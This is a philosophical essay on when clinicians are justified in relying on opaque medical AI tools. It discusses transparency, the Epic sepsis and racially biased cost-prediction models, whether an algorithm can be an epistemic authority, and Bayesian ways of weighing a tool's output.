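The main alternative to computational reliabilism is to require transparency. Durán and Pozzi quote Guidotti and colleagues, who expect transparent machine learning to increase trust because people could always find out why a decision was made. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that medicine should not use black-box algorithms at all.

Transparency can mean knowing how an algorithm works in general, how the code implements it, or what happened when it ran on a particular occasion. For a single patient, the most useful thing to know would be which facts led to the output. Durán and Pozzi describe a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a result. In one test, an algorithm classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had made $14,000 in capital gains. Very few people with such gains have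 low incomes. The method's report showed that the main causes of the classification were his marital status, relationships and education, not his country of origin.

Durán and Jongsma object that a program which explains another program is itself opaque. Suppose a second program attributes the low dose to the patient's kidney function. The oncologist has to trust that this is a true account of dose-AI, and if a third program were used to check the second, the oncologist would have to trust that one too. Durán and Pozzi add that an explanation can be accurate even when the output is wrong. Software may classify a mole as melanoma because the mole is asymmetrical and more than 6 mm wide, but knowing why it did so doesn't show that the mole is a melanoma.

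Computational reliabilism has the same difficulty, which weakens the first objection. The methods that show a tool to be reliable must themselves be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. In practice, testing can stop both regresses. Developers can compare a tool's doses with patients' outcomes, and they can test an explanation by changing the kidney reading to see whether the dose changes.

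Suppose dose-AI recommends an unusually low dose. If the oncologist knows nothing else relevant, the tool's record seems to justify believing that the dose is right. But suppose an explanation shows that the low dose resulted from a reading that showed poor kidney function, and she knows that the laboratory mixed up the sample. She should no longer believe the dose is right, even though the tool's record has not changed. An explanation can therefore help her recognize an exception that she could not identify from an accuracy figure.

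This makes explanations useful but not necessary. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors use MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain, and are still responsible for how they use them. They also accept transparency as one more sign of reliability.

Explanations may also fail to reveal the exceptions. Hanhart and Zohar cite a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, in which clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their baseline. Showing them images of what the model had used did not restore any of the lost accuracy, even though the images visibly highlighted irrelevant features.

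Someone who is justified in believing an output must still decide what to do, as the judge with a risk score did. In Durán and Jongsma's example, software detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors could both believe the result, yet one might give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

### From a population to one patient

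Hanhart and Zohar accept that a tool can earn a good record, but doubt that this is enough to justify relying on it in a particular case. They take trust to mean reduced checking, and argue that clinicians should not trust a tool's output in this sense. Like the writers who would trust only the people behind a tool, they direct trust to its developer, the regulator that cleared it, the hospital that bought it and the staff who monitor it. Regulatory clearance, adoption by a hospital and published accuracy are good grounds for trusting these people and institutions. In Hanhart and Zohar's view, however, these grounds do not by themselves justify relying on the tool's output for a particular patient.

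Their example is a trainee doctor whose 58-year-old patient has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years and has received a negative result from IDx-DR. The patient fits the authorised use, but the photograph only just meets the quality standard, and retinopathy may be more or less common at this clinic than in the trial. The trainee has good reason to trust the company and the FDA, but still has to decide whether to rely on this result.

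Hanhart and Zohar argue that depending on an algorithm differs in three ways from depending on a colleague. They are replying to the objection that doctors have always depended on colleagues whose reasoning they couldn't inspect, such as a radiologist who may recognise a tumour at a glance without being able to say how.

The first is that a doctor can argue with a radiologist and hold her responsible for a mistake, but can do neither with software. Hanhart and Zohar draw on research by Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists using algorithmic tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. Radiologists in only one department worked to reconcile the tool's findings with their own. They were reading chest CT scans, so they could scroll through neighbouring slices, adjust the contrast and compare earlier images. Radiologists in the other two departments either accepted the tool's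 outputs without scrutiny or dismissed them. They had little to investigate in a single X-ray of a hand, for example.

This study only partly supports the asymmetry between tools and human colleagues. None of the tools could answer questions, yet radiologists in one department were able to examine the outputs. Their ability to do so depended on how much other evidence they had. A doctor with a colleague's one-line report and no access to the scan would be little better off than one with only a tool's output, unless she could phone the colleague.

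The second asymmetry is that a tired radiologist's mistakes are mostly unrelated from one patient to the next, whereas a model tends to fail for whole groups that were scarce in its training data, at every hospital that uses it. A patient in such a group gains nothing from a second opinion if the second hospital uses the same model. But people can learn to predict a model's systematic errors, which they can't do with a tired radiologist's mistakes. Once a hospital knows that a model fails for a certain group, it can stop using the model for that group.

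The third asymmetry is that the evidence for a tool comes from a population, while the doctor has to decide about one person. Hanhart and Zohar consider this permanent. Larger trials, better explanations and closer monitoring would all strengthen the case for trusting the people behind a tool, but in their view that trust would still not justify relying on an individual output.

### Whether a blood test is any different

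An obvious reply to the third asymmetry is that all diagnostic evidence is statistical. Doctors who suspect a heart attack measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. They know what a high level means because researchers have measured troponin in many other patients. Those studies don't guarantee anything about the next patient, but a doctor who ignored a high result for that reason would make a serious mistake. A radiologist's credentials also rest on her training and work with earlier patients.

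Hanhart and Zohar write that a pooled AUROC of 0.96 "entails nothing" about whether a tool has classified a particular patient correctly. This is true, but doctors rarely need more than an estimate of how probable an error is, and population figures help with that. In the IDx-DR trial, which tested for diabetic retinopathy, 25 of the 581 participants with a negative result had the disease, or about 4%. A trainee can start from that figure and lower it if retinopathy is rarer at her clinic. She might then raise it for a patient who has had diabetes for 15 years and whose photograph is poor.

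The reply leaves part of the problem unsolved. Population figures are a good guide to a patient only if she resembles the study participants in the ways that affect the result. Doctors know many of the exceptions for troponin, such as kidney disease, which can raise the level without a heart attack. An opaque tool may have exceptions that nobody has noticed, and its confidence score may not reveal them. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a model can output a probability of 0.94 while being badly calibrated for the patient's group or for the camera that took the picture.

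They recommend that clinicians learn about a diagnostic tool as they learn about a drug. A doctor who prescribes a drug must know when to use it, when to avoid it and what harm it can do, but she doesn't need to know how to make it. The advice is good but fits poorly with the claim that better evidence can never justify relying on an individual output. Drug trials also report results for groups, and doctors apply them to individuals by checking for contraindications. The more defensible conclusion is that a tool's record can justify relying on an output if the doctor has also checked, as far as she can, that the patient is not an exception.

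The difference between what is true of a population and what is true of an individual may matter more in court than in medicine. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that was reportedly about 95% accurate at telling criminals from non-criminals in identity photographs. They argue that a judge who imprisoned someone for the curve of their nose would violate that person's rights, however accurate the network was. A court owes a defendant a judgment about what he did, and a statistic about people with similar faces cannot provide one. A patient has less reason to object to a diagnosis based on statistics, provided they are the best evidence available.

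### Two widely used tools that misled

Hanhart and Zohar give two examples of tools that failed despite wide use. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, which had an AUROC of 0.63 in an outside test that Wong, Otles and colleagues published in 2021. Hanhart and Zohar present its failure as systematic error that falls on particular groups. But the figures they cite cover the tested patients as a whole, so they show only that the tool performed poorly overall. Any hospital that took the model's popularity as proof of its accuracy was trusting a tool that lacked a good record.

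Other tests gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the first version. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a warning that depends on the prescription may come too late to help.

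Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Its AUROC was higher than the first version's at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

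Even with the better version, the meaning of a score depends heavily on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With those settings, a patient who scored 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. Only 13% of the patients flagged in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. A doctor who knew only the national figures could therefore misjudge a flagged patient's chance of having sepsis by a factor of two.

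The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, so its accuracy figures don't apply to them. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution test the model on its own patients. A local test is valuable to a doctor because it measures the model's accuracy on the population her patient belongs to, rather than on a distant one.

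Hanhart and Zohar's other example fits their argument better. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that identified patients who might need extra help and affected the care of millions of Americans. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, its scores made Black patients look healthier than they were.

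The software could have done well on a test of how accurately it predicted costs without revealing this error. The doctor of a Black patient with a low score would have needed to know what the software predicted, as well as how accurately. A plain statement of what the score measured would have been more useful than a detailed account of the calculation.

### Recommendations with no correct answer

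Validation needs something to compare outputs with, such as a biopsy or a patient's later health. People also ask language models for advice on hiring, purchasing and other matters where no such check may exist. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes judging a recommendation by how widely it holds when circumstances change.

A model's recommendation that college students use a laptop rather than a tablet can have one of four levels of warrant. It has no warrant if it lacks support for college students in general. It has conditional warrant if it holds for them in general but not for some narrower group, such as students of one subject. It has basic warrant if it holds for all such groups but fails in some wider or related setting, such as high school. It has strong warrant if it holds in those settings too.

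Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it with a "reliance certificate." They ask the model the same question ten more times, then reword it, for example by swapping the options or asking which is worse. Next they ask about narrower cases, and finally about broader or related ones. The category depends on the stage where the model first changes its preference. If the preference changes when they repeat or reword the question, there is no warrant.

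They tried this on seven models with 100 everyday and professional questions. The number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for the strongest GPT model they tested to 81 for a small Llama model. A model's stated confidence was an imperfect guide. Two models reported 100% confidence in their answers on whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their answers when the question was repeated and reworded.

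For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another significantly more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. In a separate test on 40 questions that experts had sorted or reviewed in advance, the certificate matched the intended category 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing among the four categories would be right about 25% of the time, so the weakest model did little better than chance.

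These results suggest that the certificate measures something, but not that a recommendation with strong warrant is correct. People can agree on a mistake, and Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant for everything it recommends. The robustness analysis that Durán and Formanek describe is a better safeguard because it compares models built in different ways. The certificate varies the question but keeps the same model, so a bias that affects every answer, such as consistently underestimating how ill Black patients are, could pass every stage unnoticed.

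The certificate is most useful when it shows conditional warrant, because the user then knows which facts to look for. If the model's recommendation changes to a tablet for art students, someone advising a student should ask what she studies. The certificate provides evidence about a particular recommendation, which Hanhart and Zohar find missing from published accuracy figures. However, Vardi and Sedoc do not treat it as permission to act. The same certificate might be enough for a low-stakes decision that is easy to reverse, but not for a high-stakes one.

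## The argument that trusting a source means replacing one's own reasons

A doctor with good grounds for relying on a tool still has evidence of her own, such as the patient's history or an earlier test. She could weigh the tool's output together with this evidence, but some philosophers argue that if she really trusts a source, or if the source is better than she is, she should let its answer replace her own reasons. They borrowed the idea from a theory of political authority, and most of them were writing about trust in people rather than software.

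### Raz's preemptive reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an order from someone entitled to give it provides a preemptive reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose an officer orders a tired soldier to keep watch until midnight. The order gives the soldier a reason to stay at his post. If that were its only effect, he could weigh this reason against his tiredness and go to bed if he was tired enough. In Raz's view, the order also gives him a reason not to act on his tiredness at all.

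Excluding a reason is different from outweighing it. If the order merely outweighed the soldier's tiredness, tiredness and a headache together might outweigh the order. If the order excludes reasons of this kind, adding more of them makes no difference. He may still think about how tired he is, as long as this doesn't affect what he does. The order presumably doesn't exclude every reason, though, and he could leave his post if it caught fire.

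An output would be decisive if it preempted all of a user's other reasons. If it only outweighed them in a particular case, it could be pivotal without being decisive, because stronger opposing evidence would have changed the result.

### Keren on taking someone's word

Keren, in *Trust and Belief*, argues that trusting someone always involves responding to preemptive reasons. He compares two people who want us to believe something. Sandy says "take my word for it", while Evelyn gives us very good evidence. In both cases we form the belief, correctly, without weighing the other evidence we have. Evelyn can fairly tell us that we should have considered all the evidence first, but Sandy can't do so without taking back her request that we accept her word. Keren concludes that both offer us evidence, but only Sandy also offers a reason not to weigh certain other evidence for ourselves.

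Keren thinks that trusting a speaker gives us a reason not to weigh other evidence. He bases this on a general view of trust as a willingness not to take precautions against the other person. A shop owner who leaves an employee alone with the till, but turns on a camera to watch him, does not trust him, even if she believes that he is honest. Her motive matters, so he has no cause for complaint if she turns on the camera to make a training film. If she means to turn it on to watch him but is so nervous that she forgets, she still doesn't trust him. When we rely on a speaker, the risk is that we will believe something false, and the main precaution is to weigh other evidence.

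Keren also uses an example from diagnosis. Reina and Rebecca examine the same patient separately, then compare their conclusions and keep them only if the conclusions match. Each relies on the other, and their agreement is useful evidence. Tim and Tom each believe a diagnosis only because each trusts the other to have got it right. Once they discover this, neither has any reason left for the belief. Keren argues that his account explains the difference, because Tim and Tom have both set their own evidence aside.

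A doctor using the first Epic sepsis model might suspect an infection, prescribe antibiotics, see the score rise partly because of the prescription, and take the high score as confirmation. To the extent that her prescription raised the score, she would be relying on her own suspicion.

Trust requires more than ignoring one's own evidence, however. In another of Keren's examples, a captain orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a private. The sergeant takes no precautions, but because of the order and not because of anything he believes about the private. A doctor who refers every patient with a positive result because her clinic requires it may be in the same position. In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) also holds that full trust requires belief. If you turn up for dinner with a friend despite doubting that she will come, she could still complain that your doubt showed a lack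 of trust.

It is less clear that people relate to a tool as they relate to Sandy. Software makes no promises, although its makers may invite doctors to accept its outputs on trust. An unexplained instruction to refer the patient resembles Sandy's request, since it gives the doctor little to examine. The safety-net alert in the German breast-screening programme is more like Evelyn's evidence, since a radiologist would hardly betray anyone's trust by taking the second look it prompts.

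Keren's conclusion also leaves room for some precautions. He writes of reasons against "certain" precautions and says that trust is incompatible with "excessive" ones. Trust comes in degrees on his account, and the amount of evidence it excludes depends on the source. An expert's word excludes more evidence than the word of someone who merely had a better view of what happened. The expert's word can also make it irresponsible for us to judge the matter ourselves, while the observer's word often only permits us not to. Keren doesn't say exactly which precautions remain acceptable, so someone could agree with him and still think that a doctor who trusts a tool may check one result in twenty.

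Jäger (2022) argues in *Epistemic Authority* that even if accepting Sandy's invitation means setting our own evidence aside, we still need to know whether accepting is rational. It may often be better to give a speaker's word special weight and lower our guard only partly. Keren's best answer is that trust makes our beliefs less sensitive to our own evidence but more sensitive to the speaker's evidence, which may be better. The argument then depends on the quality of the source rather than the nature of trust.

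### The track-record argument

In a 2012 book, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that treating someone as an authority on what to believe partly means letting the fact that they believe something replace our other reasons for or against it. She holds that we should treat a person as an authority when we conscientiously judge that believing what they believe is more likely to give us the truth than working it out ourselves. Keren ties this replacement, called preemption, to trust rather than authority.

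Her main support is an argument from Raz. If he accepts an authority's judgment, he writes, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". Spelled out in full, the argument has these steps:

1. On a certain kind of question, the authority is right more often than the layperson.
2. A layperson who always adopts the authority's answer will make mistakes exactly as often as the authority does.
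3. A layperson who weighs the authority's answer against her own reasons will sometimes reach a different answer.
4. When she does, she is more likely to be wrong than the authority is.
5. Weighing therefore leads her to make more mistakes than always adopting the authority's answer.
6. She should form beliefs in the way that leads to the fewest mistakes, so she should let the authority's answer replace her own reasons.

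The fourth step is the weakest, because it doesn't follow from the first. Software may generally read chest X-rays better than a family doctor but do worse on the few patients about whom she knows something an X-ray cannot show. If she overrules the software only in these cases, she may make fewer mistakes than it does. Whether she does depends on how well she can identify those patients, which is partly a statistical question.

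The last step also goes further than the argument supports. Jäger separates Zagzebski's claim that we should adopt the authority's view from her claim that we should drop our own reasons in favour of the fact that the authority holds it. A track record depends only on which answers a person gives. Two laypeople who always give the authority's answer will have the same record, even if one of them also keeps her own reasons for it.

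Constantin and Grundmann, in their own *Epistemic Authority*, defend replacement differently, using the idea of an undercutting defeater. Grundmann explains this idea with an example in *Preemptive Authority*. Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that they are under a red light. Their appearance no longer gives Fred a reason to think they are red, although he has not learned that they are some other colour.

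Constantin and Grundmann think that an authority's belief gives a layperson a reason to adopt it, and also a reason to think that it comes from a better evaluation of the very evidence she has. They conclude that she should stop relying directly on that evidence. They came to call this "source-sensitive" defeat, because it concerns the credibility of the source of a person's evidence. Unlike the track-record argument, it explains why her own reasons should stop counting in the case in front of her.

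### Evidence that the source did not have

The defence works only if the authority has evaluated the layperson's evidence, and Jäger doubts that we can generally assume this. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight that would pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, said 5,500 feet was enough, and gave him a different route without explaining why. Bocheński eventually obeyed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but the story doesn't show whether he knew Bocheński's reasons or had an answer to them.

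Grundmann replies that an expert has typically considered all the relevant evidence, including the layperson's. This may be true of an ophthalmologist who has questioned and examined a patient, but it is rarely true of software. If a patient tells his doctor that his sight got worse last week, IDx-DR cannot have taken that into account because it analyzes only photographs, so its result gives the doctor no reason to think she has misjudged that fact.

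Constantin and Grundmann also reply by limiting the authority's domain. An astronomer can predict when a comet will return much better than a layperson can. But on the predicted night, anyone with good eyesight can tell whether the comet is visible. If the layperson looks and sees nothing, she need not defer, because her method is now at least as good as the astronomer's. Jäger finds this odd, since it seems to imply that the astronomer would also lose his authority if the layperson looked and saw the comet.

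The implication is less odd if a source is an authority only on particular questions. The astronomer can remain an authority on the comet's orbit without being one on what is visible tonight. A diagnosis is harder to divide this way. A sepsis score and a doctor's bedside examination are both evidence about whether the patient has sepsis, and neither clearly makes the other unnecessary. If the score has no authority whenever the doctor has useful evidence of her own, it will seldom replace her reasons.

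In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends Constantin and Grundmann's argument against some objections but uses it to support a more limited thesis, which allows rational disagreement with authorities in a small range of cases. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Jennifer Lackey argues that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them.

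### Agreement between the user and the source

Most arguments for replacement are about disagreement. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger argues that Zagzebski's view is especially problematic when the authority and the layperson already agree. Suppose a family doctor suspects that a patient has diabetic retinopathy because his blood sugar has been high for years, and diagnostic software then gives a positive result. On Zagzebski's view, if the software is an authority, the doctor should now base her belief on the result alone. It seems strange that she should have to set aside a good reason because the software confirmed her suspicion.

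Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger sets out, puts the point in terms of probability. Let *p* be the belief, *a* the fact that the authority holds it, and *r* the layperson's own reason for it. Dormandy argues that

Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*).

She argues that the belief is more probable given both the authority's view (*a*) and one's own reason (*r*) than given *a* alone. She assumes that *a* and *r* are consistent and logically independent, and that neither makes the other less probable. If she is right, someone who drops *r* ends up less confident than their evidence warrants.

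Defenders of replacement answer that this counts the same reason twice, because the authority has probably used *r* already. Jäger replies that *r* is not the same reason as the fact that an authority believes *p* partly because of *r*, so a person can use both. But even if the two facts are different, the second may not add anything. If a tool reports a probability that already accounts fully and correctly for the patient's blood sugar, the doctor should not raise that probability again because of the blood sugar. But if the tool used only photographs, the blood sugar may be new information, and she has good reason to keep it. Dormandy's inequality therefore holds in many cases, but not in every case where the two agree.

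Jäger also thinks that replacing one's own reasons fits poorly with learning. A good teacher usually wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than abandon their reasons and repeat her conclusion. A trainee who replaced her reading of every scan with the software's might give more correct answers while learning little about scans.

### Absurd answers and corrupt authorities

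Zagzebski herself discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills. The patient should obviously stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that people who have let an authority replace their own reasons have no reasons left for rejecting such advice. She also worries about people who grow up in a community of terrorists or white supremacists. These people will choose their authorities by the community's standards, and may sincerely judge that those authorities are more likely to be right than they are themselves.

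Grundmann answers that an expert's judgment replaces only those of a layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's own domain. The layperson can still notice that other experts disagree, that the expert has made a logical mistake, or that what he says has false implications in another field. Grundmann accepts that these reasons are enough to reject only some absurd answers, but points out that some absurd-sounding answers are true. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it could stand about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people would guess that the gap would be close to zero.

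This reply protects people from rejecting surprising truths, but it is demanding for a professional who uses a tool. Suppose software recommends ten times the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug. Grundmann would let the oncologist consult a colleague or look for a misplaced decimal point. But her knowledge of safe doses seems to belong to the software's domain, so if the software were an authority for her, she would have to set that knowledge aside. It is hard to believe she should, especially when waiting to check would do so little harm.

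Jäger responds to Lackey's other worry by pointing out that racists and fanatics are not authorities if authority requires actually being in a much better position to know. This answers the objection to the theory but does little to help people inside the community, who cannot tell that their leaders are not authorities.

### Whether an algorithm can be an authority

Some people may distrust black-box tools because they fear having to replace their own reasons with the tool's output. A patient who keeps hearing that software beats doctors, and who meets only doctors who defer to it, may feel that nobody can challenge its diagnosis and that she must believe it. This explanation is a guess about motives. If it is correct, these people assume that accepting a tool's authority means giving up every safeguard. But people can lower their safeguards only partly. A patient with no opinion of her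 own might accept the software's answer but ask for another test if an earlier one disagreed or if the treatment was dangerous.

Philosophers also disagree about whether software can be an authority. On some accounts an authority must have beliefs and be able to explain its reasons, which would seem to rule out a program like IDx-DR. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, follows Rico Hauswald in thinking that some AI systems may qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". What matters on this view is that the source is reliable and in a better position than the user. Lange takes the apparent authority of existing systems as a reason to reject accounts that require beliefs. This inference is a little hasty, since people also rely on thermometers without thinking of them as authorities. Jäger allows that instruments can have authority but suggests that it is less fundamental than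 people's, because people produce the instruments.

Another argument against treating medical AI as an authority has nothing to do with beliefs. Western medicine looks for causes and tests them against observation, whereas these systems find statistical patterns. As long as doctors want to know what causes an illness, AI should count as one of their tools, like scanners and blood tests, and be judged by the standards of medical practice. The argument is more persuasive for treatment than for detection. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug will help needs to know what it would change in the patient. But a system could be far better than she is at spotting small haemorrhages in a retina without representing what caused them.

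### Lange's total evidence view

Lange uses the term AI preemptionism for the view that an artificial authority's output replaces the user's own reasons for or against a claim. He rejects this view because he thinks the usual objections to replacing one's reasons are stronger when the source is an AI. A system's strong record may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. Software also doesn't hesitate or express doubt in ways that might warn them of a mistake. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has no other grounds for the diagnosis.

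He defends a total evidence view, on which the user adds the output to her other reasons and gives it substantial weight. In practice, he says, she should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain for which the system has been validated.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
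- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

The final instruction sounds more like replacement than weighing. If none of the four conditions holds, the user gives the system's answer whatever she would have concluded herself. The first three conditions are also close to what Grundmann allows, since he limits authority to a domain and lets laypeople consider disagreement among experts. A defender of replacement could therefore accept most of Lange's rule.

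However, the rule can be read as a form of weighing. If the system has already taken proper account of everything the user knows, her reasons add nothing to its answer, and weighing all the evidence would lead her to the same conclusion as deferring. "Otherwise defer" is then a shortcut for cases in which she has nothing to add, and its reliability depends on how well she can recognise those cases.

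For many clinicians, the fourth condition will hold almost all the time. A doctor who has spoken to her patient usually knows something relevant that the software did not receive. Lange suggests that she could give the system the new information and ask again, or weigh her reasons against its conclusion. The first option is unavailable with a tool that accepts only photographs. A total evidence view should support the second, but Lange's rule doesn't specify how much the doctor's evidence should change her view. A small doubt about an old symptom and a clear laboratory result would trigger the same condition.

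Lange hopes that his view will help professionals keep their skills, because it requires them to stay alert for reasons not to defer. That seems likely only if they keep examining patients themselves. A doctor could check a system's approved uses and published error rates every day without practising diagnosis. Lange also thinks that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. Even a firm supporter of the replacement view has no reason to tell doctors to set aside their own evidence for a tool as weak as the first Epic sepsis model.

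### Reopening a question and acting on the answer alone

The debate over replacement conflates the claim that trusting a source excludes re-examining its answer with the claim that it requires acting on that answer alone. Keren gives good reasons for a version of the first claim. If a doctor asks a colleague whether a scan shows a fracture, says that she trusts him, and then checks the scan herself in case he is wrong, her trust is at least incomplete.

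Keren's argument does not support the second claim. On his account, an action is a precaution only if the person means it to guard against being let down. Suppose a doctor accepts the software's diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy but delays the referral because the patient is about to have heart surgery. The delay is not a precaution, because she isn't guarding against a mistake by the software. She has never given it authority, in Nickel's sense, over the referral. Merely acting on an output is not enough for trust either, as the example of the sergeant who follows orders shows.

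Whether weighing an output against other evidence counts as re-examining it depends on what the user trusts the tool to do. If a doctor trusts a sepsis score to settle whether her patient has sepsis, she reopens that question when she weighs the score against his blood pressure. But she may trust it only as an estimate based on the data in his record. She can then accept the estimate without checking it, add what she has just learned at the bedside, and reach a different conclusion about the patient.

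## How much weight an output should get

A doctor who adds a tool's output to her other evidence has to decide how far it should change her mind. Lange's total evidence view leaves this open. Probability theory offers an answer in Bayes' rule, a theorem about how new evidence should change the probability of a claim. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4, because the claim is true once for every four times it is false. In this form, the rule is:

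odds after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the output is if the patient has the condition than if the patient does not. For a positive result, it equals the sensitivity divided by the share of healthy people whom the tool flags.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a tool detects it with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The tool wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 5, or 18. It raises the odds of disease from 1:49 to 18:49, which is a probability of about 27%. Among 10,000 patients, the tool would flag 180 of the 200 with the disease and 490 of the 9,800 without it, so 180 of its 670 positive results, or about 27%, would be correct.

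The doctor in this example fully accepts the tool's stated accuracy, but she should still think that a flagged patient is probably healthy. If she treated every positive result as conclusive, she would be wrong about nearly three in four flagged patients.

The same positive result should raise the estimated probability of illness by more for a patient who already seemed more likely to be ill. If symptoms had put the probability at 20%, the result would raise it to about 82%. A negative result, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, would lower a probability of 2% to about 0.2%.

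Whether 27% is high enough depends on what the doctor might do next. She should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of acting on a healthy patient divided by the benefit of acting on an ill one. Suppose a timely referral does 19 times as much good as a needless one does harm. The threshold is then odds of 1 to 19, or a probability of 5%. The positive result raises the patient's probability of disease from below this threshold to well above it, so it changes whether she should refer the patient, even though the diagnosis remains uncertain. An operation that could badly injure a healthy patient might have a threshold of 85%, and 27% would be far too low to justify it.

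Two judgements that are each too weak to justify action can justify it together. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one judgement is available and it is positive, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both are available and positive, it is 83.1%. A doctor who treats only when the probability is above 50% would therefore treat on two positive judgements but not on either one alone.

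### Replacing and weighing with the same numbers

According to the track-record argument for replacing one's own reasons, a person who weighs a more reliable source's answer against her own will make more mistakes than a person who adopts it. Suppose a tool answers a question correctly in 90% of cases and a clinician in 70%. The two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, and neither's accuracy depends on which one is true. Their errors are independent, meaning that the clinician is no more likely to be wrong when the tool is wrong.

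The odds are 9 to 1 that the tool's answer is right and 7 to 3 that the clinician's is. If they agree, multiplying the odds gives 63 to 3, so the shared answer is right about 95% of the time. If they disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 in favour of the tool's answer, which is then right about 79% of the time.

The tool's answer is more probable either way, so a clinician who weighs it against her own judgement will always choose it. She will make exactly as many mistakes as a clinician who replaces her judgement with the tool's. The argument depends on weighing sometimes producing a different answer, which never happens here.

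The two clinicians still differ in how confident they are. The one who replaces her judgement with the tool's is always 90% confident, while the one who weighs the tool's answer against her own is 95% confident when they agree and 79% confident when they disagree. Suppose the next step requires 85% confidence and there are 1,000 patients. The first clinician acts on the tool's answer for all of them and is wrong 100 times. The second acts on it only for the 660 patients where she and the tool agree, and is wrong 30 times. She investigates the other 340 further, and they include 70 of the tool's 100 mistakes.

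A defender of replacement might say that the first clinician can treat her disagreement as a cue to look again. But then her own reasons would affect what she does about this patient, which replacement was supposed to prevent.

Weighing did not improve the choice of answer because the clinician used only the two overall success rates. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a more general result by Peng and colleagues, who showed that a rule based only on each party's overall accuracy generally cannot outperform both parties. To do better than the tool, the clinician needs to know something about the particular case.

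### Shared errors and shared evidence

Independence is a strong assumption, because a dirty lens, for example, can mislead both the software and a doctor who reads the same photograph. With the accuracies above, 90% for the tool and 70% for the clinician, both are wrong in 3% of cases if their errors are independent. The table shows what happens at the same accuracies if they are wrong together more or less often.

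| Cases in which both are wrong | Tool's answer correct when they agree | Tool's answer correct when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 3% (independent errors) | 95% | 79% |
| 6% | 92% | 86% |
| 10% (the clinician shares every tool error) | 87.5% | 100% |

The more errors the tool and the clinician share, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides. In the last row, agreement slightly lowers the probability that the tool's answer is right, which was 90% before the clinician gave hers. Her disagreement also becomes a weaker reason to doubt the tool. At 6%, the probability that the tool is right stays above the 85% threshold even when she disagrees, so her disagreement no longer justifies further investigation. At 10%, she is wrong whenever they differ, so her disagreement can't expose any of the tool's mistakes.

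*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) states a principle that forecasting researchers have known for decades, that any method of combining judges can improve accuracy only to the extent that their errors are uncorrelated. That extent is hard to determine. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that combines a model's predictions with a person's by using a record of the person's past errors. The cases used to train the model can be entirely separate from those used to measure the person. This works only by assuming independence, and separate sets of cases can't show whether the model and the person fail on the same patients.

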